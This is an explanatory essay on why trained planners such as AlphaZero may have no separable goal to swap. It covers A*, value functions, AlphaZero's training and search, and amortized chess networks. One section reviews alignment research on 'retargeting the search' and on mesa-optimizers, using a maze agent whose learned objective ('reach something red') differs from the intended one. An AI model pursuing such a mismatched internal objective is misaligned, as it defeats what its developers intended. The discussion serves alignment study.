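# Value functions that absorb the objective: why a learned planner may be unable to take a new goal

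## What does it mean to swap a planner's goal?

A planner is a program that chooses actions by working out where they would lead. Some planners can easily be given a new goal, while others plan well for one goal but have no obvious place to put a different one. The difference matters most for trained planners, because training can build the goal into the numbers that the planner uses to compare its options, which may leave no separate goal to replace.

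A route finder and a chess engine differ in what a programmer would have to change to give them another goal. A route finder that runs A* (pronounced "A-star"), a search algorithm from 1968, takes any start and any destination on its map. A chess engine is built only to win at chess.

To change the route finder's goal, the user just types in a different city. Suppose the chess engine's new goal is to get its king to the far edge of the board before the opponent's king gets across. The code that generates legal moves can stay, and changing the few lines that recognise a finished game and score the result would take an afternoon. The engine's estimate of who stands better is harder to change. It needs this estimate because it can rarely follow a game to its end and has to stop after some number of moves. A king in the middle of an open board, which is in danger in ordinary chess, is halfway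 to its goal in the new game. Somebody would have to rework the estimate, and it isn't obvious how much of the old one could be kept.

An *objective* is whatever scores a system's results, such as the win condition of a game. A *goal* is an objective that consists of reaching a particular state, or any one of a set of states. *Retargeting* a system means giving it a new objective while leaving the rest of its planning machinery unchanged.

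### Where the goal sits in A*

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, designed A* to find the cheapest path through a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by links that each have a cost. On a road map the nodes are cities and the costs might be miles. The user names a start node $s$ and a set $T$ of goal nodes, often with only one member. At each step the algorithm picks, from the nodes it has found and not yet dealt with, the one with the lowest value of

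$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to node $n$, and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the cheapest remaining cost from $n$ to a goal node. If the chosen node belongs to $T$, the algorithm stops and reads off the path. Otherwise it "expands" the node, which means that it looks up the node's neighbours, computes $f$ for each and adds them to the candidates. In the paper's small example the start has links of cost 3 and 7 to two nodes. Expanding the nearer one turns up a second way to the other, at 3 + 3, and its $g$ drops from 7 to 6.

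An estimate that guides a search in this way is a *heuristic*. Hart and colleagues gave the example of the airline distance to the destination, which is never longer than the distance by road. They proved that A* finds a least-cost path whenever $h$ never exceeds the true remaining cost. Setting $h$ to zero everywhere also meets this condition, but the search then has no guidance and will generally expand more nodes.

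So the goal enters A* in two places, the stopping test and $h$. It has no part in $g$, which looks back to the start, and none in the map. In a route finder both places read the same entry: type "Seattle", and the program tests for Seattle and measures airline distances to Seattle. That shared entry is what makes the swap so easy. (A driver who wants the fastest route in place of the shortest changes the objective in another way, through the costs on the links, and $h$ then has to be an estimate in minutes.)

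A bug might leave the goal unchanged in one of the two places. If a driver in Los Angeles asks for San Diego, about 120 miles south, but $h$ still measures the distance to Seattle, San Diego gets an $f$ of roughly 120 + 1,060 = 1,180. Seattle, at the far end of the road north, gets about 1,135. The search therefore works its way up the entire Pacific coast before it reaches San Diego. The stale heuristic only slows the search, which still finds the right road because A* continues until it reaches a goal node.

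Straight-line distance is a heuristic that accepts any destination as an input. Whether good heuristics in general accept any goal is disputed.

### Rewards, values and look-ahead

Most descriptions of planners that learn use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by collecting rewards. A *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as a chess position and whose turn it is. An *action* is one of the options available in that state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. A *reward* is a number that the system receives after an action, and the usual objective is to maximise the total. In chess, the reward could be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any move before the end of the game.

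A *value function* estimates how well the objective will be met from a given state under a given way of acting. The optimal value function, $V^*$, gives the figure for the best possible policy. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which *Planning and Learning Using Adaptive Entropy Tree Search* (2021) writes in two parts and which fits on one line:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

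Here $s$ is the current state and $a$ runs over the actions available in it. $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The symbol $s'$ stands for a state that might come next, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that it does. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much a reward loses in worth by coming later. In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. (In a game for two, the opponent's reply is part of "wherever that action leads".)

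Suppose there are five rooms in a row, entering room 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Room 4 has a value of 1, because one step earns the reward. Room 3 has a value of 0.9, room 2 has 0.81 and room 1 has 0.729. Someone with this list can reach the reward by always walking towards the higher number, without knowing what the reward is or that there is one. If the reward moves to room 1, every value changes except that of room 3, which is in the middle, and someone following the old list goes the wrong way from rooms 2, 3 and 4. The reward function $R$ is a separate term in the equation and can be replaced, but the solution is a list of values with no separate term for the reward.

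A* fits the same framework. If every mile counts as a reward of −1 and $\gamma$ is 1, the shortest remaining distance from a node is $V^*$ with its sign reversed. So a heuristic in A* and a value function in a game program estimate much the same quantity. But the route finder recalculates its estimate for each destination, while the list of room values holds only for one prize in one room.

*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that when the rules of the environment are known in advance, learning reduces to planning, and one can in principle solve the Bellman equation directly. Chess meets this condition, but it has far too many positions to work through. Its rules and opening position define every possible game only implicitly, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

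Engines therefore use *look-ahead*, which means working out the results of possible moves and replies from the current position before choosing a move. *Beyond Games* (2023) classes this as "decision-time planning", since the program does it afresh each time it has to act. The possible continuations form a tree. Where a branch reaches the end of the game, *terminal scoring* gives the true result, using an objective that a programmer has written out explicitly. The engine stops following most branches well before that point. The position where it stops is a leaf, and the number it assigns to that position is the *leaf evaluation*. In AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi, a trained neural network produces this number.

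A route finder using A* can keep searching until it reaches the destination, so a heuristic for the wrong city only delays it. But a chess engine has to choose a move long before its search reaches checkmate, so it relies on its evaluations of the leaf positions. If those evaluations serve the wrong objective, the engine plays the wrong move.

### Retargeting a system that nobody programmed to plan

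In both programs, a person can open the code and see where the goal is. A large neural network may have learned a planning procedure during training, but nobody can open the network and see where the goal is. John Wentworth's 2022 post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search*, proposes using such a procedure, if it exists, to align AI systems, which means getting them to pursue what people intend.

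The proposal depends on *general-purpose search*, which Wentworth defined later in 2022 as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Its key property is that one can retarget it by passing in a different problem or goal, as with A*, his own example. The range need not include every problem one could write down, which would be computationally hopeless. The process also need not list possible plans and score them one by one. Scoring the returned plan against the goal is a test of whether the search works. The definition covers only planning, so a system also needs ways to gather information and carry out its plans.

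Suppose a trained system contains such a process, and researchers have very good interpretability tools, which read off what a network computes. In Wentworth's recipe, the researchers first find the system's internal concept for whatever they want it to aim at, perhaps the user's intention. Next they find the internal search process. Then they rewire the search, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept. In the discussion under the post, he added that only the outermost call to the search should get the new target. A search of this kind will often call itself on smaller problems, as when planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle starts with a route to Sacramento, and those inner calls should carry on as before.

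This depends on two assumptions, and Wentworth grants that either could fail. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that a wide variety of minds and machines will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. If it holds, the network already contains a concept close to the one the researchers want, and they can point to it. If it doesn't, they have to build the concept from the ones the network has. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of a system that has no concept of a human but does have "feathers" and "bipedal". If the researchers define a human as a featherless biped, as Plato did, the definition also includes a plucked chicken.

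The other assumption is that the trained system contains a retargetable search process at all. Value functions put this one in doubt.

Earlier work on alignment has a closely related concept, the *mesa-optimizer*. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses this term for a trained model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". This internal objective, called the mesa-objective, may differ from the base objective, which training used to select the model.

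Without the requirement of explicit representation, almost anything would count as an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but Hubinger and colleagues deny that it optimizes for anything, because no search goes on inside it. For them, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. They also describe the main danger as a mismatch between two objectives, which requires the system to have an objective of its own. Their toy case is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may head competently for the red objects. If the network represents "reach something red" as a separate item, a researcher could hope to find it and replace it with "reach a door", and the agent would immediately apply its maze skills to the new target. This is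 why Wentworth says that retargeting would completely eliminate the mismatch. If the preference for red is instead spread through thousands of learned judgements about which corridor looks promising, there is no separate item to replace.

Chess engines with trained evaluations fall between these two cases. Hubinger and colleagues count a hand-written tree search with learned heuristics, the best method for chess and Go at the time, as an optimizer. Such an engine does search, and its terminal scoring is an explicit objective. Yet for most of a game its choice of move depends on the leaf evaluation, where nobody wrote the objective down. If we gave it the king-march game by changing only the terminal scoring, it would still examine thousands of continuations before every move, but it would use them to keep its king safe in a corner until a finished game came within range of the look-ahead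 and the new goal began to count.

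## How does the objective get into a learned value function?

AlphaZero is a useful example because its designers gave it the rules of each game and almost nothing else. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, ran one algorithm on chess, shogi and Go and trained a separate network for each. The chess network learned from millions of games against itself that kings belong in corners and that a rook is worth more than a knight. One can trace each step from the checkmate rule to the finished network.

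### The network and the search

The network takes a position $s$ and computes two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The network takes a chess position as 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares. These record where the pieces are now and where they were in the previous seven positions, who may still castle, and how near the game is to a draw by repetition or lack of progress. The *policy output*, $\mathbf{p}$, gives a probability for each move. The *value output*, $v$, is a number that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The two outputs share most of the network's layers and have separate layers only near the end.

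AlphaZero doesn't play straight from either output. It uses both in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up the tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, a later DeepMind paper on chess, give the procedure in full. For every move $a$ in every position $s$ of the tree, the program stores a visit count $N(s,a)$, an average value $Q(s,a)$ and a prior $P(s,a)$, which is the policy output's probability for that move. Each simulation starts at the current position and keeps following the move with the highest

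$$Q(s,a) + C\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

until it arrives at a position that is new to the tree. $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position so far, and $C$ sets how much the search explores. The part after the plus sign is a bonus. It favours moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as a move's own visits pile up.

At the new position, the program runs the network once. The policy output supplies the priors for the moves available there. The program includes the value output in the average $Q$ of each move on the path to that position, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. If the simulation reaches a finished game, the program uses the game's score instead of running the network, according to the *Alphazero Primer* from Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero), an open-source engine based on AlphaZero. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move and drew a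 move at random in proportion to the visit counts. In matches, it played the move with the most visits.

### The only place where winning comes in

Training starts with random parameters. The program plays both sides of a game, searching before every move, until the game ends and the rules give a result $z$, which is 1, 0 or −1. For each position along the way it keeps the result and the search's visit shares, written $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

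$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

and plays more games with the updated network.

The value term, $(z-v)^2$, penalises wrong forecasts. If the network rated a position 0.6 for a player who went on to lose, the term is $(-1-0.6)^2 = 2.56$, and training lowers the network's rating of that position and similar ones. The policy term, $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}$, pulls the policy output towards the search's visit shares. If the search spent 70% of its visits on a move that the policy output had given 10%, that move adds $-0.7 \times \ln 0.1$, or 1.61, to the loss. It would add only 0.25 if the policy output also gave it 70%. The remaining term only keeps the parameters small. This loss is still the usual choice, and *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), for example, uses the same value and policy terms for its standard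 version.

The win condition, checkmate, enters these formulas only through the function that turns a finished game into $z$. The program uses this function both to label its training games and to score the finished games that its simulations reach. Before training, a programmer could rewrite it so that the first king to cross the board won, without changing the rest of the learning procedure. AlphaZero trained on 44 million chess games, so its information about the objective amounted to 44 million numbers, each of them 1, 0 or −1, plus the results of any finished games its searches reached. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) identifies this scarcity of results as something that slows learning, since a game of 80 positions supplies 80 policy targets but only one independent result.

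In the early games, both sides move almost at random, so the result carries little information about the opening positions. It carries more about positions near the end, such as a bare king against a queen and a rook, so the value output improves there first. Later searches that stop at such positions then get a usable estimate without playing on to mate. This leads to better moves, which make the results depend more on earlier play, and the value output improves for earlier and earlier positions.

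The policy output learns about winning indirectly. The loss compares it with the visit shares, not with the game result $z$. The visit shares depend on $Q$, which averages value outputs and true results. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) isolates this route with a module that steers only the search. The module's output does not enter the network or reach the value output. If the network still favours the same moves after the researchers remove the module, the preference must have come through the visit shares and the self-play games.

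After training, the objective is present in the terminal scoring, the value output and the policy output. The terminal scoring is still easy to change, but the two outputs are computed from millions of mostly shared parameters, and no single parameter represents checkmate. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) trained a new network from scratch for a version of chess in which stalemate counts as a win, although that rule changes only $z$.

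Adding an objective also required training a new value estimate. Zahavy and colleagues wanted a team of AlphaZero players that would win but also play differently from one another, so they added a reward for unusual placements of the pieces. The search could add up this reward along the paths it examined, but only as far as the leaf. They trained a third output to estimate the reward beyond the leaf, and the search then used a weighted mix of this estimate and the existing value estimate.

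### A corridor in which the prize moves

A longer version of the row of five rooms shows how much look-ahead it takes to overcome an old value function when someone changes only the terminal scoring. Take a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, and an agent that can step left, step right or stay. In training, reaching cell 10 paid 1 and ended the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9 for every step, including the last, the agent learned the value function

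$$V_{\text{old}}(s) = 0.9^{\,10-s}$$

which falls from 0.9 in cell 9 to 0.349 in cell 0. Now the prize moves. Reaching cell 0 pays 1 and ends the episode, while cell 10 pays nothing and no longer ends it. The agent examines every sequence of $D$ steps and takes the first step of the best one. It scores arrival at cell 0 correctly, but if a sequence stops anywhere else it still uses $V_{\text{old}}$.

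Suppose the agent is in cell 4 and looks three steps ahead. Walking right takes it to cell 7, which has an old value of $0.9^3$. Discounting that by the three steps gives $0.9^6$, or 0.531. Walking left takes it to cell 1, for $0.9^3 \times 0.9^9 = 0.282$. The agent therefore goes right, away from the prize. With a fourth step of look-ahead, walking left reaches the prize in cell 0 and scores $0.9^4 = 0.656$. Walking right still scores 0.531, because the extra step adds one discount and removes one from the old value, so the agent now goes left.

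From cell 6, the new prize is six steps to the left and the old one is four steps to the right, at cell 10. At depth 6, walking to the new prize scores $0.9^6$, or 0.531. Walking to cell 10 and staying there for two steps scores $0.9^6 \times 1$, so the two plans tie. The new prize doesn't score higher until depth 7, where the score for the old one drops to 0.478.

The general condition takes three lines to derive. Call the distance to the new goal $n$ and the distance to the old one $m$.

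- If $D < n$, no sequence reaches the new goal, and the old values always favour going right.
- If $D \geq n$, going left scores $0.9^n$. Going right scores $0.9^D \times 0.9^{m-D} = 0.9^m$ when the search can't get past the old goal, and $0.9^D$ when it can get there and wait. Both cases together are $0.9^{\max(D,m)}$.
- Since a higher power of 0.9 is a smaller number, the agent turns round only if $D \geq n$ and $n < \max(D, m)$.

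In practice, the agent needs a depth of $n$ if the new goal is nearer than the old one, and $n+1$ otherwise.

| Search depth | Agent heads for cell 0 from | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | cells 1 to 3 | none |
| 4 | cells 1 to 4 | none |
| 5 | cells 1 to 4 | cell 5 |
| 6 | cells 1 to 5 | cell 6 |
| 7 | cells 1 to 6 | cell 7 |
| 10 | cells 1 to 9 | cell 10 |
| 11 | cells 1 to 10 | none |

An agent with a depth of 3 that starts in cell 4 moves to cell 5, which is farther from the prize, and continues to the far end. It never comes back, because it can't reach cell 0 from there in three steps.

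The old values add at most one step to the look-ahead needed to find the prize, since an agent that scored every leaf as zero would also need a depth of $n$. With a shallower search, however, the zero-scoring agent has no preference and may wander into range of the prize, while the agent with the old values goes the wrong way every time.

The number of possible sequences also grows quickly with depth. The corridor has $3^6 = 729$ sequences of six steps and 2,187 of seven. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) put the average number of legal moves in chess at roughly 30 in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. At that rate, one move and one reply already make about 900 sequences, more than the 800 simulations AlphaZero ran per move in training. In the game where a king has to cross the board, it needs seven moves from its home row. With the opponent's six replies in between,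 the new goal is 13 half-moves away, or roughly $10^{19}$ sequences.

AlphaZero's search differs from the corridor agent's in ways that both help and hinder it under new rules. It has no discount, and $v$ always stays below 1, so a certain win under the new rules outranks any estimate, however distant the win is. But $Q$ is an average. If 99 simulations through a move return −0.2 and one reaches a win, $Q$ rises only to −0.188. Later simulations will return to the winning line and raise the average further, if the simulation budget lasts.

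Zahavy and colleagues show that a real search can do very badly when the value output is wrong, even with the objective unchanged. They gave their AlphaZero two sets of chess puzzles and a million simulations for each position. It solved 11.76% of one set and 3.64% of the other, a collection of blocked positions and similar traps. Chess players had picked or composed the puzzles to fool computers, so these rates don't describe ordinary play. One position was a draw, but the value output predicted a win, and after the search the estimate was a loss. When AlphaZero then trained on self-play games that started from the puzzle positions, without seeing the solutions, the rates rose to 76.47% and 96.23%.

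### The move that never gets a visit

The corridor agent searches every sequence, so only its value function is a problem. AlphaZero mostly searches moves that its policy output rates highly, and that output was also trained under the old objective.

Take a position with 800 visits and an exploration constant of 1.5. One move has a prior of 0.001 and no visits yet. Its bonus is

$$1.5 \times 0.001 \times \frac{\sqrt{800}}{1+0} \approx 0.04$$

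AlphaZero gives an unvisited move a $Q$ of 0, the value of a draw. If the favourite has a $Q$ of 0.3, the unvisited move is about 0.26 short, and the search never tries it. The move could win on the spot under the new rules and the terminal scoring would have no chance to register the win, because the program scores only the positions it visits. (In self-play, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the current position, so that unlikely moves sometimes get a turn. That noise is a training device.)

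The constant of 1.5 is, if anything, high. In AlphaZero, $C$ starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits, reaching about 1.29 after 800. By that formula, the move with the prior of 0.001 would get its first visit only after more than 20,000 visits. ÚFAL's *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021), lecture slides from Charles University in Prague, notes that the AlphaZero paper gave no experiments to support its settings.

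A fast computer solves this problem at the current position but not deeper in the tree. AlphaZero examines 80,000 chess positions a second, so it would pass 20,000 visits at the current position in well under a second. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) observes that the moves' scores (value plus bonus) approach one another as the search runs. This makes it easy to calculate how many visits a move will get. After a minute, or nearly five million simulations, a move with a prior of 0.001 and a value that stays 0.3 below the favourite's has had about 50 visits. If the plan then needs another unlikely move, the position where it has to be played is still about 20,000 visits short. The king-march game needs seven king moves in a row, most of which would look absurd in ordinary chess.

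A longer search does loosen the policy output's hold. According to *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020), AlphaZero's visit shares approximate the probabilities $y$ that maximise

$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P, y), \qquad \lambda_N = C\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available moves and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another and is zero when they are identical. The search picks moves of high value and pays a penalty for departing from the prior. With 30 moves and $C$ at 1.5, the weight $\lambda_N$ is about 0.051 after 800 visits and 0.0053 after 80,000, so a hundred times as many simulations make the penalty about a tenth as heavy. For retargeting, this is less help than it seems. As the old policy output fades, $Q$ takes over, and outside the lines that reach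 a finished game $Q$ consists of the old value output.

Some newer versions give unlikely moves a better chance of being searched. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses Gumbel AlphaZero, which draws a set of candidate moves at random, weighted by the policy output, and then eliminates the weaker ones in rounds. An unlikely move may be drawn and get a fair number of simulations. But Gumbel AlphaZero changes how moves are selected only at the current position, so it does little to help find a plan whose unlikely moves come later.

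### When the two outputs disagree

Anyone who hopes to retarget such a program by editing the network has to decide whether to edit the policy output or the value output, because the two don't always change together. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaZero's policy and value outputs can contradict each other. The paper calls this "policy-value misalignment", a term unrelated to human intentions. The cause is the loss, which has a term for each output but none that requires them to agree.

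The Cornell team began with noughts and crosses because the game is small enough to check the network's outputs against the correct values in every legal position. Their AlphaZero quickly learned to play perfectly, but its value output was badly wrong in many positions, mostly ones that rarely or never came up in training. In some, it confidently predicted a loss when the player could win. In several of those positions, the policy output still picked the winning move.

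For Connect Four and for noughts and crosses on a 4-by-4 board, the researchers made a trained AlphaZero play 100,000 games in which it always chose the move its search ranked lowest. They collected the positions near the end of the game where the value output was far off, and found 52,768 in Connect Four and 10,241 in noughts and crosses, with average squared errors of 2.36 and 2.63. The largest possible squared error is 4, for rating a certain win as a certain loss. The counts are more informative than the averages, which were bound to be high because the researchers kept only positions with large errors.

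To measure disagreement, Grupen and colleagues converted the values of the positions one move ahead into move probabilities and computed the KL divergence from the policy. It averaged 0.975 in Connect Four and 1.41 on the 4-by-4 board. These figures probably overstate the conflict, because values run only from −1 to 1 and the conversion can therefore never produce a confident choice. If one move wins and six lose, the winning move gets a probability of only 0.55, so a policy that was certain of the same move would still score about 0.6. The direct examples, in which a winning move appears alongside a forecast of defeat, are better evidence. The games were tiny and the networks small, so the numbers don't carry over to chess.

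*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a 2025 study of the strong chess network Leela Chess Zero, found a subtler kind of disagreement. In a set of puzzles that the policy output got wrong, the value output preferred the position after the right move 97.0% of the time. At the puzzle positions themselves, the two outputs agreed. The value output gave an average winning chance of 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in puzzles that the policy output solved. This is because the value output estimates how games turn out when the network plays in its usual way, so a win that the policy output would miss adds little to the estimate. A value function therefore contains assumptions about the player as well as the objective, and changing the policy output makes some of the values out of date even if the win condition stays the same.

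A designer might try to avoid the problem by giving the network a single output for both jobs. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested something close to this on a 9-by-9 Go board, where one shared output for the policy and the values of moves worked substantially worse than separate outputs. Splitting the jobs between two fully separate networks did help, but it took about twice as much computation.

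If a researcher can edit only one output, the value output is the better choice. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that replacing the value output with random numbers makes AlphaZero's play almost random, while replacing the policy output with equal probabilities only somewhat weakens it. A researcher could therefore fit a new value output for the king-march game and make the policy output uniform. With 30 legal moves, each prior would then be 0.033 and the bonus for an unvisited move after 800 visits would be about 1.4, large enough for the search to try every move. However, the search would be much broader and shallower, and AlphaZero would have to play the new game many times to learn the new value output.

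Editing only the policy output would achieve much less. The search would explore king marches first, score the resulting positions as it would in ordinary chess, and shift its visits to other moves. If training then continued with the value output held fixed, those visit counts would become the new targets and train the policy output back towards guarding the king.

It would also be hard to tell whether an edit had worked. Grupen and colleagues stress that search masks disagreement between the policy and value outputs, since their AlphaZero played perfectly while its value output was wrong in many positions. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which contains a later version of the study, adds that the program played considerably worse when it had to choose moves from the policy output alone. A researcher who tests an edited program by watching it play may therefore see good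 moves even though one output still reflects the old objective, and the fault may show up only in a position that the search handles badly.

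## What is lost when search is replaced by a trained estimate?

Instead of searching before every move, as AlphaZero does, a program can play whatever move a network rates highest. Researchers have measured how much weaker this makes a chess program. More search can reduce this loss, but it doesn't necessarily fix the separate loss that appears when somebody changes the objective.

### Solving each case, or training one function for all of them

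Let $x$ be a case, such as a chess position, $y$ a possible answer, such as a move, and $f(y;x)$ a score for that answer, where lower is better. *Direct optimization* solves each case as it comes up:

$$y^*(x) = \arg\min_y f(y;x)$$

The right-hand side means "the $y$ with the lowest score". A route finder that runs A* works this way, with routes as answers and length as the score. *Amortized optimization* trains a single function $\hat y_\theta$ in advance on cases drawn from a distribution $p(x)$:

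$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\big[\mathcal{L}(\hat y_\theta, x)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the cases. For a new case, the program computes $\hat y_{\theta^*}(x)$. The method is called amortized because the computation used for training is spread over all the later cases. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives an example in which a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds for a batch of 1,024 problems, while solving the batch from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

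Amos calls a model "fully amortized" if it goes from the case to the answer without access to $f$. A "semi-amortized" model does consult $f$ while it works, for example by starting from a learned guess and improving it over several steps:

$$y^{t} = y^{t-1} - \alpha\,\nabla_y f(y^{t-1};x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_y f$ gives the slope of the score, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Suppose the score in training was $(y-x)^2$, so the model learned to guess $y = x$. The score then changes to $(y+x)^2$, which is lowest at $y = -x$. For $x = 8$, a fully amortized model would still answer 8, which is 16 away from the new best answer of $-8$. If the model instead starts at 8 and takes gradient steps on the new score with $\alpha = 0.25$, each step halves the distance, and after four steps the answer is only 1 away.

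AlphaZero's search also consults an objective as it works, through the terminal scoring, but the win condition gives no slope to follow.

A designer also has to choose what the training loss compares. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, a 2024 paper that follows Amos's classification, sets out the two options:

$$\ell^{\text{reg}} = \lVert \hat y_\theta(x) - y^*(x)\rVert^2, \qquad \ell^{\text{obj}} = f(\hat y_\theta(x);x)$$

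The regression loss, $\ell^{\text{reg}}$, needs solved examples, while the objective-based loss, $\ell^{\text{obj}}$, needs only a way to score answers. The two losses can lead to different functions. Suppose the score is $(y^2-1)^2$ and lower is better, so 1 and −1 are both perfect answers. If half the solved examples give 1 and half give −1, regression pulls the function towards their average, 0, a worse answer than either. Training on the score itself would favour 1 or −1.

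Changing the objective $f$ under a regression loss requires solving the training examples again. Under an objective-based loss, a programmer can edit $f$ but must then retrain the function. With either loss, a fully amortized function has no separate $f$ to edit after training.

### The amortization gap

Suppose the ideal settings for a heater are 0 on a mild day, 1 on a cold day and 4 on a freezing day, and the penalty is the squared distance from the ideal. The dial goes only up to 3. Someone who solves each day separately picks 0, 1 and 3, for a total penalty of 1. If the days are instead numbered 0, 1 and 2 and a single rule, "setting = $\theta$ times the day's number", has to cover all three, the best $\theta$ is 1.5, which gives settings of 0, 1.5 and 3 and a total penalty of 1.25.

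The penalty of 1 is the *approximation gap*. It arises because no dial setting is perfect for a freezing day, so only a better heater could remove it. The extra 0.25 is the *amortization gap*. It comes from using one simple rule for all three days, and a better rule could remove it.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured both gaps in networks that learn to generate images from a small number of hidden variables. Training such a network requires an estimate of which hidden values could have produced each image. The exact distribution is too expensive to compute, so an encoder network picks a distribution $q$ from a simpler family in one pass. The quality of $q$ is a number $\mathcal{L}[q]$ that never exceeds $\log p(x)$, the log of the probability the model gives to the image, and equals it only if $q$ is exact. If $q^*$ is the best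 member of the family for that image, the shortfall splits into two parts:

$$\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q] = \underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

Cremer and colleagues found $q^*$ by optimizing $q$ separately for every image. On handwritten digits, with the simplest family, the three quantities averaged −89.80, −91.23 and −92.57, so the approximation gap was 1.43 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and the amortization gap was 1.34. The gaps were 3.06 and 4.22 on clothing images, and 14.75 and 37.47 on simplified colour photographs, so on these harder images most of the loss came from the encoder. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap on clothing from 4.22 to 3.09. They took these measurements on training images, and the amortization gap could well be larger on new ones.

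### A chess player that doesn't search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well amortization could work in chess. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess, extracted about 530 million positions, and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in each position. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds per move and estimated the chance of winning from 0% to 100%. Producing the resulting 15.3 billion labels would have taken one machine about 8,864 days.

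They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 270 million parameters to predict the label from the position and the move. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted winning chance.

The network was trained by regression on solved examples, and it learned about winning only through Stockfish's percentages. Any forced mate counted as 100%, whether it took three moves or five, so training gave it no signal to favor the quicker one. It sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to win. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when both rated all five above 99%, so their player still used some search.

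They compared playing strength in Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated $d$ points higher should score $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of the available points, or 76% for a lead of 200.

| Network | Elo without search | Elo with search | Difference | Expected score of the searchless player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, against Stockfish | 2299 | 2711 | 412 | 9% |
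| AlphaZero, value output | 1992 | 2470 | 478 | 6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value output | 2418 | 2858 | 440 | 7% |

The first row compares a student with its teacher, which differ in much more than search. Stockfish can use earlier moves, whereas the student receives only the current position and can't detect when a move would make a position occur for the third time, which allows a draw. The AlphaZero and Leela rows isolate the effect of search better because each compares the same network with and without it. Comparisons between rows are less controlled because AlphaZero and Leela, unlike the student, learned from self-play and receive the game's history.

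The ratings also depend on how much search each program gets. AlphaZero and Leela had 400 simulations per move, half of what AlphaZero used in training. Stockfish reached 2935 when it searched the position as a whole for about 1.5 seconds, roughly the same total time as 50 milliseconds on each legal move. The 412-point gap therefore understates how far the student is behind Stockfish.

The rating depends even more on the opponents. The 270-million-parameter network had a Lichess rating of 2299 against other programs and 2895 against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that the network might have failed to win, that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that people and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.

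### Stronger networks since 2024

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer designed around the geometry of the board and trained on Leela's self-play games. The transformer reached 2374 when it played the policy output's top move and 2466 when it compared the values of all legal moves, on a scale that fixes the network of Ruoss and colleagues at 2299. Playing the policy output's top move took less than a fiftieth of the older network's computation per move.

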